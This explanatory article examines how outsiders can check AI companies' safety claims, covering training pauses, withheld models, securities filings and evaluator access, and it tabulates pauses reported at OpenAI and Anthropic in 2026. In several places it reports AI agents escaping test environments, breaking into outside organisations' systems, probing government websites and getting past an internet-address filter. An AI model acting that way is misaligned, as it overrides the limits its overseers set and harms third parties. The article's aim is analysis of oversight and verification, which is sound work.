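# What AI companies' checkable actions show about AI risk: pauses, changed safeguards, filings and commitments

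## Which actions by AI companies can outsiders check?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They publish a great deal about the dangers of their products and what they do to limit them. The actions they describe include pausing a training run, withholding a finished model from release, rewriting a safety policy, filing papers with a regulator, and giving an outside evaluator workspace and access to company systems. Such actions are often better evidence than statements, but most people learn of them from the company's own announcements. How well outsiders can check an announcement depends mostly on the stage of a model's development or use at which the action happens and on what record it leaves.

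### The life of a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It produces the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage while it is happening, but they can see some of the spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures give a sense of scale but don't reveal what the machines are running on a given day, which companies keep secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more openness but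 accepts that early news of a pretraining run would be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The public also depends on what companies choose to report about this stage. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic slowing their RL training to improve safety, and cites the two companies' own posts.

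The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses the model for its own work, often well before selling it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies these in-house systems as the ones the public and policymakers know least about. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires companies to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to describe how they have used their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither set of rules specifies what the public should be told.

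Once a model is publicly released, outsiders can buy it and test it, but they are testing a product with its safeguards on. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company may keep some dangerous systems in-house, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and that tests of the public product will miss both.

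### What companies publish

Three types of document fill part of the gap. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it requires for which capabilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic lists two on its Transparency Hub web page. The Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the company revised it in February 2026. The Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025 and was written to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the company's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks from all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and submits it to outside review.

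Companies write all of these documents themselves, and they leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, covered 13 companies. Stanford University (2025) reported an average score of 40 out of 100, well down on the year before, though the researchers also changed their indicators and set of companies between editions, which may explain some of the fall. A low score shows that a company discloses little, not that its AI is dangerous. Companies also redact documents, removing information before publication. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it used a version with five passages that the public one lacks.

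### Five grades of evidence

The five grades below sort claims by what supports them, roughly from those that require the least trust from an outsider to those that require the most.

The easiest actions to check are those anyone can observe, such as whether a model is on sale, which any would-be customer can find out. But a model that is not on general sale may still be in use. Anthropic did not put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general sale, but gave it to launch partners for defensive security work and then to more than 40 other organisations. Its own staff had also used it widely during the later stages of development.

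Dated public documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, come next. Anyone can read the policy, quote it back to the company and compare it with an earlier copy. It proves what the company wrote on a certain date, but not whether staff then followed it. Companies also revise their documents, so a reader who quotes a policy without its date may be quoting a version that has since been replaced. METR (2026), for example, specifies that it reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and allows for an updated one.

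Some statements carry legal liability, meaning that a material falsehood exposes the company to lawsuits or penalties. The main example is the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, and the risks it lists include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, and omitting a warning is far more dangerous for a company than including one. The filing's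 figures are more useful evidence. For example, it gives a headcount of about 5,300, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and a company has little to gain and something to lose by misstating that number.

Outsiders with inside access can confirm other actions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools in October 2026. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore still have to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than having to trust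 the company's. Such access also depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

The weakest grade of evidence is what only the company says. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. He may well mean it, but the promise has no threshold, date or outside judge, so it is hard to think of an event that would show he had broken it. The message also leaves out a distinction that appears in thezvi's reading of the S-1, which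 is that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. This is compatible with the promise, since a company can take care over its own models without holding back the field.

The order of the grades is rough. An evaluator inside a company may quickly learn things that no securities filing would contain, and a company is liable only for what it had to state or chose to state. A high grade also doesn't mean that an action is important. Anyone can confirm a product's price, but when a training run stopped may matter a great deal, and outsiders may have only the company's word for it.

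### One announcement, five claims

A company might say in one blog post that it is withholding its newest model from release and that it has delayed its next large training run by two months, moved 200 staff to safety work, used the new model to fix 3,000 software flaws, and let in an outside evaluator. The dated, public post is evidence only that the company made these five claims, so each claim needs its own grade.

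| Claim | Grade on the day | Record that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Release withheld | Anyone can observe that the model is not on sale; that it was ready is the company's word | An earlier dated document with a planned release date, and a list of who already has access |
| Training run delayed | Company's word | The original schedule and the computing logs, in the hands of an outsider with inside access |
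| Staff moved to safety | Company's word | Headcount by team, before and after, in a securities filing or in payroll records that an auditor inspects |
| 3,000 flaws fixed | Company's word | A public list that identifies each flaw and gives the date of its fix |
| Evaluator admitted | Company's word | A statement from the evaluator, with the terms of its access |

Saying that a model was "withheld" implies that it was finished and that the company would otherwise have sold it, but a company whose model was late or disappointing could describe the delay the same way.

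The training delay is even harder to check, because outsiders know neither the planned date nor the actual one. A later release is weak evidence of a delay, since release dates slip for many reasons. Contracts for computing power do not reveal a delay either, because the company pays for the machines whether they are training the delayed model or serving customers.

The 200 staff may only have been relabelled, since a company can rename a team without changing anyone's work. A total headcount like Anthropic's 5,300 would be the same whether or not 200 people had changed jobs. Payroll records would show the transfers, but only examining the work or interviewing the people doing it would show whether their work had really changed.

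The software flaws are the most promising of the five to check, because other people hold much of the evidence. Whoever maintains the affected program usually publishes the fix, and many flaws receive a number in a public catalogue. With a list of the flaws, an outsider could pick fifty at random and look them up. They would also need to check whether the company counted flaws found as flaws fixed, and how many were trivial. The company may have a good reason to delay listing some flaws, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

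An outside evaluator can easily confirm that a company gave it access. The terms of that access deserve more attention, including what the evaluator may see and publish and who can strike out passages. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

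### Observing, auditing and assessing risk

Observing an action, auditing a claim and assessing risk require different evidence, though people often confuse them. Observing an action means establishing that it happened, for example that the model is not on sale. Auditing a claim means checking a specific statement against evidence, such as comparing the two-month delay with the computing logs. Assessing risk means finding out how dangerous a model is, which requires testing the model and the safeguards around it. Charnock and colleagues give an example of a safeguard test that looked for weaknesses regardless of what the company had claimed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and for security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

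An outsider who succeeds at one of these learns little about the others. The logs might prove that the run stopped for exactly two months without showing what the model can do, and an evaluator might carefully measure the model's abilities but not check whether the company kept its promise to delay.

Sources use different terms for outside checks. Brundage and colleagues call checking a specific claim "verification" and measuring a system or organisation "evaluation", and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work that does both with deep access to private information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats third-party assessment as separate from broader auditing and from checks on legal compliance. So when a company announces that outsiders have "assessed" or "audited" it, readers first need to find out what those outsiders did.

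Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and only at the highest level can they rule out serious deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible, so the audits available then could catch mistakes more easily than deliberate deception.

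Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, raises a more basic objection. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is too early to talk about auditing them. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view. Her objection applies much more strongly to a claim such as "our models will remain under human control", which has no settled test, than to a two-month delay, which an auditor with the schedule and the logs could check.

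## What does a company's action show about AI risk?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei wrote that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security around its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anyone who takes this delay as a sign that AI is dangerous is inferring that the delay took place, that worry about safety caused it, and that the worry is correct.

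Whether a company delayed training, why it did so, and whether its model is dangerous are separate questions that need different evidence. Training schedules and computing logs could confirm the delay, but they would look much the same if the company had stopped because its data wasn't ready. Internal messages from before the announcement would be better evidence of motive. Minutes showing that the board was afraid would not prove that the model is dangerous, because the board may have misread the company's tests. Only testing the model can establish whether it is dangerous, and the danger doesn't depend on whether the company pauses.

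Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. So even if the announcement is entirely true, it shows that Anthropic wanted a higher standard, not that it had found something alarming.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an informed sender can credibly tell a less informed receiver whose response affects them both. Economists call such a message cheap talk when it takes no resources to send and a lie carries no penalty. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender reveals only the rough category its information falls into, and that, under certain assumptions, messages are more informative when the two parties want similar things.

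For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants its response to match the danger, but the company wants a response 0.1 higher, perhaps because alarm brings it attention. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each one, so the public can't trust them. The company can still credibly send one of two rough messages, "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public responds at the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no company gains by sending the wrong message. If the company wanted a response 0.25 or more above the true danger, the public could learn nothing from its messages. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants less alarm than the facts justify.

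An action can be more informative than words if it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Such an action is called a costly signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out the logic for employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and education does not change what either group produces. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* but the more productive group only *y*/2.

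Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for their education, compared with 1 if they don't study, so they don't. More productive workers would keep 1.25, so they study. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, and any threshold between 1 and 2 would do the same.

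A critical assumption in Spence's model is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality it is supposed to reveal. If education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing, despite the expense.

A pause is evidence that a company is worried only if an unworried company would lose more by pausing, on balance. This is often true, because a worried company gets something for the lost weeks, such as a lower chance of disaster, while an unworried one just falls behind. But a company whose data centre is late loses little by announcing a pause, whatever it believes. Spence also notes that an attribute can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. Likewise, a delay to improve security may be good evidence that a company fears theft of its model's weights but poor evidence that it fears losing control of the model.

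Another problem is that employers in Spence's model can see the education, whereas outsiders may not be able to see what an AI company has done. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without performing the action behind it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see its delay. Until someone checks, a company could announce a pause without bearing the cost of one.

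Lying can still hurt a company. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, one reader expected a whistleblower to expose a fake pause, and another thought faking one would sacrifice Anthropic's credibility for very little gain. Such harm is plausible for a company that will make many more announcements, but it depends on enough employees knowing what the training cluster is doing and being willing to talk.

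Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Statements that carry legal liability are closer to verifiable disclosure, though people sometimes lie in them.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the concept of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report defines these signals mainly by the political, reputational or financial loss a sender would suffer by backing down, and it distinguishes four mechanisms. Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models. Sunk costs are incurred from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Installment costs are incurred in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recoup them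 over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

In its case study of private companies, CSET classes Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost because the company gave up potential revenue. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that the company wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. That uncertainty was a good reason to wait, but it is not a finding that the model was dangerous. CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

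### How far should a pause move an estimate?

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has evidence of serious danger. Suppose also that a company with such evidence pauses 60% of the time, and a company without it pauses 15% of the time for other reasons. The same method works with other figures.

Out of 100 such companies, 20 hold the evidence and 12 of them pause. Of the other 80, 15% pause, which is also 12. Half of the pausing companies therefore hold evidence of danger:

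0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

Now suppose that pausing also wins good publicity, so companies without the evidence pause 40% of the time. Then 32 of them pause, along with the 12 that have it, and the chance that a company that pauses has the evidence is 12/44, or about 27%. The pause is weaker evidence than before, even if it is just as long and expensive, because more companies would pause anyway.

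Not pausing is also evidence. With the original figures, 8 companies with evidence of danger and 68 without it don't pause, so learning that a company hasn't paused lowers the estimated chance that it has such evidence from 20% to about 11%.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 5% would reach only about 17% after the same pause, so two people can agree entirely about how companies behave and still disagree about what a pause means. All these percentages concern what the company holds, not whether its evidence is any good.

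Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy is a reason to raise the 15%. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, pushing competitors to copy them. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If this works, it may well make the industry safer. But it also gives companies that aren't worried a reason to behave like companies that are, so the behaviour is weaker evidence of what any company believes.

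### Other reasons to pause or warn

The 15% covers every reason for pausing other than evidence of danger, and critics mention publicity most often. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summarises the supposed routine as "scare, hype, release". A delay that a company never advertised would point towards real concern, because the company could not expect publicity from it. Anthropic's six-week delay is a mixed case. According to Tech Trenches, the company mentioned a delay among the risk factors in its October share filing, a month before the essay made headlines, and buying by index funds could explain some of the rise in its share price on the day of the essay.

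How a company uses a slowdown is also informative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use their slowdowns to put serious preventative controls in place, which still seemed to be missing. New controls that outsiders can test would be hard to explain as publicity alone.

A company may also want rules that burden its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The text of the proposed rules is better evidence of motive than anyone's impression of sincerity. A company seeking an advantage would favour requirements that it already meets and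 smaller rivals can't afford, and would resist those that restrict it most. A company worried about AI risk would accept the proposed limits itself before the law required it to.

Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is consistent with Anthropic hoping the law will slow its rivals, but also with it fearing that it will fall behind if it waits alone. Some of Amodei's other requests are modest, which counts against the theory that he wants regulation to hold back competitors. He started with transparency laws, which would do little to hold them back. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises him for this because he believes that very powerful AI may be only a year or two away.

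A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need the machines for later stages of training, so the "pause" would be part of the normal cycle. A shortage would be an unlikely cause if a schedule dated before the decision showed pretraining due to begin in November on machines that were ready and reserved for it.

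Sometimes a government is responsible for a delay. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post, quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI would limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of business customers at the request of the Trump administration, and says that Anthropic had pulled its Fable model in response to the government. Such a delay is evidence of what the government wants, and the post's author suspects that the government may care more about controlling what models say than about safety. The text and date of the request would show the cause of the delay, as would the model's release as soon as officials dropped their objection.

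A company may also hold back a product because it is weak or unfinished. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* also mentioned reports of disappointing results at OpenAI and Google. Independent scores for a withheld model would help show whether the company withheld it because it was weak or because of concern about risk. If the model clearly beats everything on sale, weakness is not the reason, though it might still be too expensive to run.

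A company can be worried about risk, short of chips and pleased with the headlines all at once. The important question is then whether it would have paused without the worry.

### GPT-2, the first famous case

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes this as staged release, with time between versions to analyse risks and benefits.

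Outsiders could confirm, without having to trust OpenAI, that it had withheld the full model. The public could not download it, each release had a public date, and four outside research organisations studied the unreleased version.

The motive was much more disputed. A critique reproduced by Zeus News mocked the "puffy press release", and KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a review by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation that the company wanted hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributed that phrase to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model.

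Apart from any alarm or wish for publicity, OpenAI hoped that its decision would help the field develop norms for publishing more powerful systems, and it called the decision an experiment. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have "a test case of a full staged release process". The length of the delay is therefore a bad measure of how much OpenAI feared GPT-2, because the company spent at least the last part of it finishing the experiment.

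Outside research confirmed that GPT-2 had some of the abilities behind the fear. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

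This doesn't show what an immediate release would have done, because the public didn't have the full model during those nine months. The 774-million-parameter version, public since August, provides partial evidence. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. If the full model had been capable of mass deception, this slightly smaller one should probably have caused some visible trouble in the autumn. But two or three months is a short time to look for misuse, and OpenAI might have missed careful misuse.

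Marcus sees the 2019 announcement of GPT-2 as showmanship that Anthropic repeated in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and points out that several of the 2019 announcement's authors later moved to Anthropic. But the eventual release of GPT-2 doesn't favour his reading, since a company that was sincere about staged release would also have published the model in the end.

Evidence about the danger itself is more useful for comparing the two cases. The Decoder argues that the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos found in operating systems and browsers are real evidence. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, replied that Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 such vulnerabilities. Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, but Newport thought it hard to judge the real improvement while Anthropic kept Mythos private.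 In general, the more completely a company withholds a model, the less outsiders can check its reason for doing so.

### When a worried company carries on

A company that keeps developing AI does not always think the risk is low. It may believe that AI is very dangerous and still build it, because it expects rivals to build it anyway and less carefully. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

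A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gave illustrative numbers for why a worried company might keep developing AI. The company might see about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself, and a 60% chance if it leaves the race to others. It would then have reason not to stop alone, even though it sees a 20% chance of disaster if it continues. Anyone judging the company by its conduct would greatly underestimate its fear.

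If competition means that companies with evidence of danger pause only 20% of the time instead of 60%, and the other figures in the Bayes calculation stay the same, a pause raises the estimate from 20% to just 25%. The absence of a pause lowers it to about 19%. In a tight race, then, continued training is almost no evidence of what a company believes.

But a company with no worries can make the same argument. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could, in theory, stop themselves. The objection is weaker against a single company than against all of them together, because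 one company's pause would not stop the others.

A better test of such a company is whether it takes precautions that wouldn't put it far behind its rivals. Competition doesn't justify guarding model weights poorly, for example, since a thief who copies them helps the company's rivals. An offer to slow down if everyone else does is less informative. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's earlier conditional pledge as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. That may be too harsh on a company that means it, but outsiders will learn whether it does only if rivals accept and the company has specified in advance what would count as acceptance.

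## How can a pause in training or release be documented?

AI companies and journalists use the word "pause" for several different decisions. A company can withhold a finished model from release or withdraw one that customers already use. It can stop reinforcement learning, delay pretraining or put off internal deployment. It can also impose a waiting period during which staff may not use a new model to help build its successor. The evidence these decisions leave ranges from plentiful to almost nonexistent, so a record of a pause should start by identifying which kind it was.

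### What each kind of pause leaves behind

Withdrawn access is the easiest kind of pause to document, because customers have their own logs of when a model stopped responding. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export restrictions. Anthropic didn't choose this pause, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous the company thought the models were, and anyone counting safety pauses should list it separately.

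Outsiders can also see that a model is not on sale, but only once they know it exists. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so for about the first two months customers had no way to notice that it was being held back. The February date rests on Anthropic's own statement.

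Stopping reinforcement learning leaves no public trace at the time. The evidence is in the company's computing logs, which would show the training jobs ending and no similar jobs starting elsewhere. A delay to pretraining is harder to establish because no job ended. Besides the logs, an investigator would need the original schedule and proof that the machines and data were ready.

A company can document a delay to internal deployment with access permissions and usage logs, which show who could use the model and when they first used it. During a waiting period, staff may still use the model for some purposes, so the logs have to show what each job was for as well as when it ran.

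### The fields of a usable record

A usable record of a pause has seven fields: what stopped, what continued, the start, the end, the trigger, the condition for resuming, and who outside the company confirms it. What continued is easy to leave out, but it matters because a company that stops its largest training run and gives the same machines to a slightly smaller one has hardly slowed down. Outsiders can judge whether the company restarted too early only if the condition for resuming is one they could check, such as "when an outside evaluator has failed to break our monitoring" rather than "when we are confident."

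OpenAI's pauses began in July, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had immediately paused runs of trained frontier models in its research clusters if those runs could execute code.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

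Two more pauses came in September, both at OpenAI. The company stopped work on its most capable models after one of them gained internet access, and it resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October.

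In the tables below, a dash marks a blank.

| OpenAI | July | August | September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Frontier model inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code | RL on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Planned October release |
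| What continued | — | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences, as a test | — |
| Start | Immediately after the intrusion | — | 20 September | Reported 28 September |
| End | — | After two weeks; 28 August for the largest run | 1 October | — |
| Trigger | Hugging Face intrusion | The intrusion; early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | A research model gained limited internet access | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
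| Condition for resuming | — | For the largest run, validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | — |
| Who confirms it | — | — | — | Anyone can see whether the model is on sale |

Anthropic's first entry comes from *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which the company posted on 31 August, a month after reporting that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The other two come from Amodei's November essay.

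| Anthropic | Evaluations and RL, reported 31 August | Pretraining, reported 30 November | General release, reported 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | External cyber evaluations; RL in higher-risk environments | Pretraining of the next frontier model | General release of new frontier models |
| What continued | — | Smaller-scale pretraining research | Sale of existing models |
| Start | — | November, with no day given | — |
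| End | After several weeks, for RL | January at the earliest | — |
| Trigger | — | A decision to require a higher standard; no incident, according to Anthropic | Poor detection of misuse |
| Condition for resuming | — | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Better detection of misuse |
| Who confirms it | — | — | Anyone can see what is on sale |

The bottom rows are nearly empty. For every pause in training, the company is the only source for the claim that training stopped. A blank there means that readers can't check the company's claim against another source, not that the pause was fake.

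Some of the blanks may never have an answer. OpenAI might never release GPT-6.1 Astra, because a later model could replace it. thezvi already refers to a GPT-6.2 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The accurate entry under "End" may then be "superseded" rather than "resumed" or "still on hold".

The number of pauses is also less definite than it looks in the tables. OpenAI's July and August entries could be two stages of one response to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the total depends on whether they count as one pause or two. The tables' fields are therefore more useful than the count for comparing companies.

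### How reports of one pause differ

Journalists described OpenAI's August pause differently. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause covered "some aspects of AI training" and that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The summary line of Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes the company as "pausing frontier training efforts", which a reader could easily take to mean all of them.

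The scope of the September pause is harder to establish, partly because OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "Other" excludes the run in which the incident happened, which OpenAI had already stopped. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining learns from text and doesn't use tools. If it applies only to inference, pretraining had to stop too.

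The Associated Press reported in a headline that OpenAI was pausing the training of its latest models, which suggests that all training stopped. OpenAI's restart announcement better fits a pause in reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI wrote that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models", and didn't mention pretraining. The pause therefore covered reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether it ever covered pretraining too.

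Accounts also differ on what triggered the pause. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's own report attributed it to an agent in a training run that got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. In the first account, OpenAI was reacting to months of trouble that had become public, while in the second it was reacting to a new failure that same day. Both could be true, since the earlier incidents may have made OpenAI quicker to stop, but they suggest different conclusions about how the company responds to warnings.

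NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet access to 2 September. OpenAI said that it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV probably dropped the final digit of "20", but the date matters because 2 September would mean that OpenAI kept training for 18 days after the internet access before it paused.

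The public heard about the pause on about 25 September, five days after it began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The announcements were four weeks apart, but the pause lasted a week and a half. A record therefore needs both the date each event happened and the date the company disclosed it.

OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences and had AI agents attack them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. OpenAI described using its strongest models for this testing, so some of them were apparently still running with tools, even though the pause covered that use. The exception is sensible, but it belongs under "what continued" in a record of the pause.

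One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. After OpenAI reported it, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI did at least some of the security work it described, but not that it stopped training while doing it.

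Outside evaluators have not filled that gap. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Their findings came from a pilot review earlier in 2026, so even verifying the fixes would not have confirmed the September pause.

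OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman raised the pause again on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they also want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and they ask every frontier company to commit to the same.

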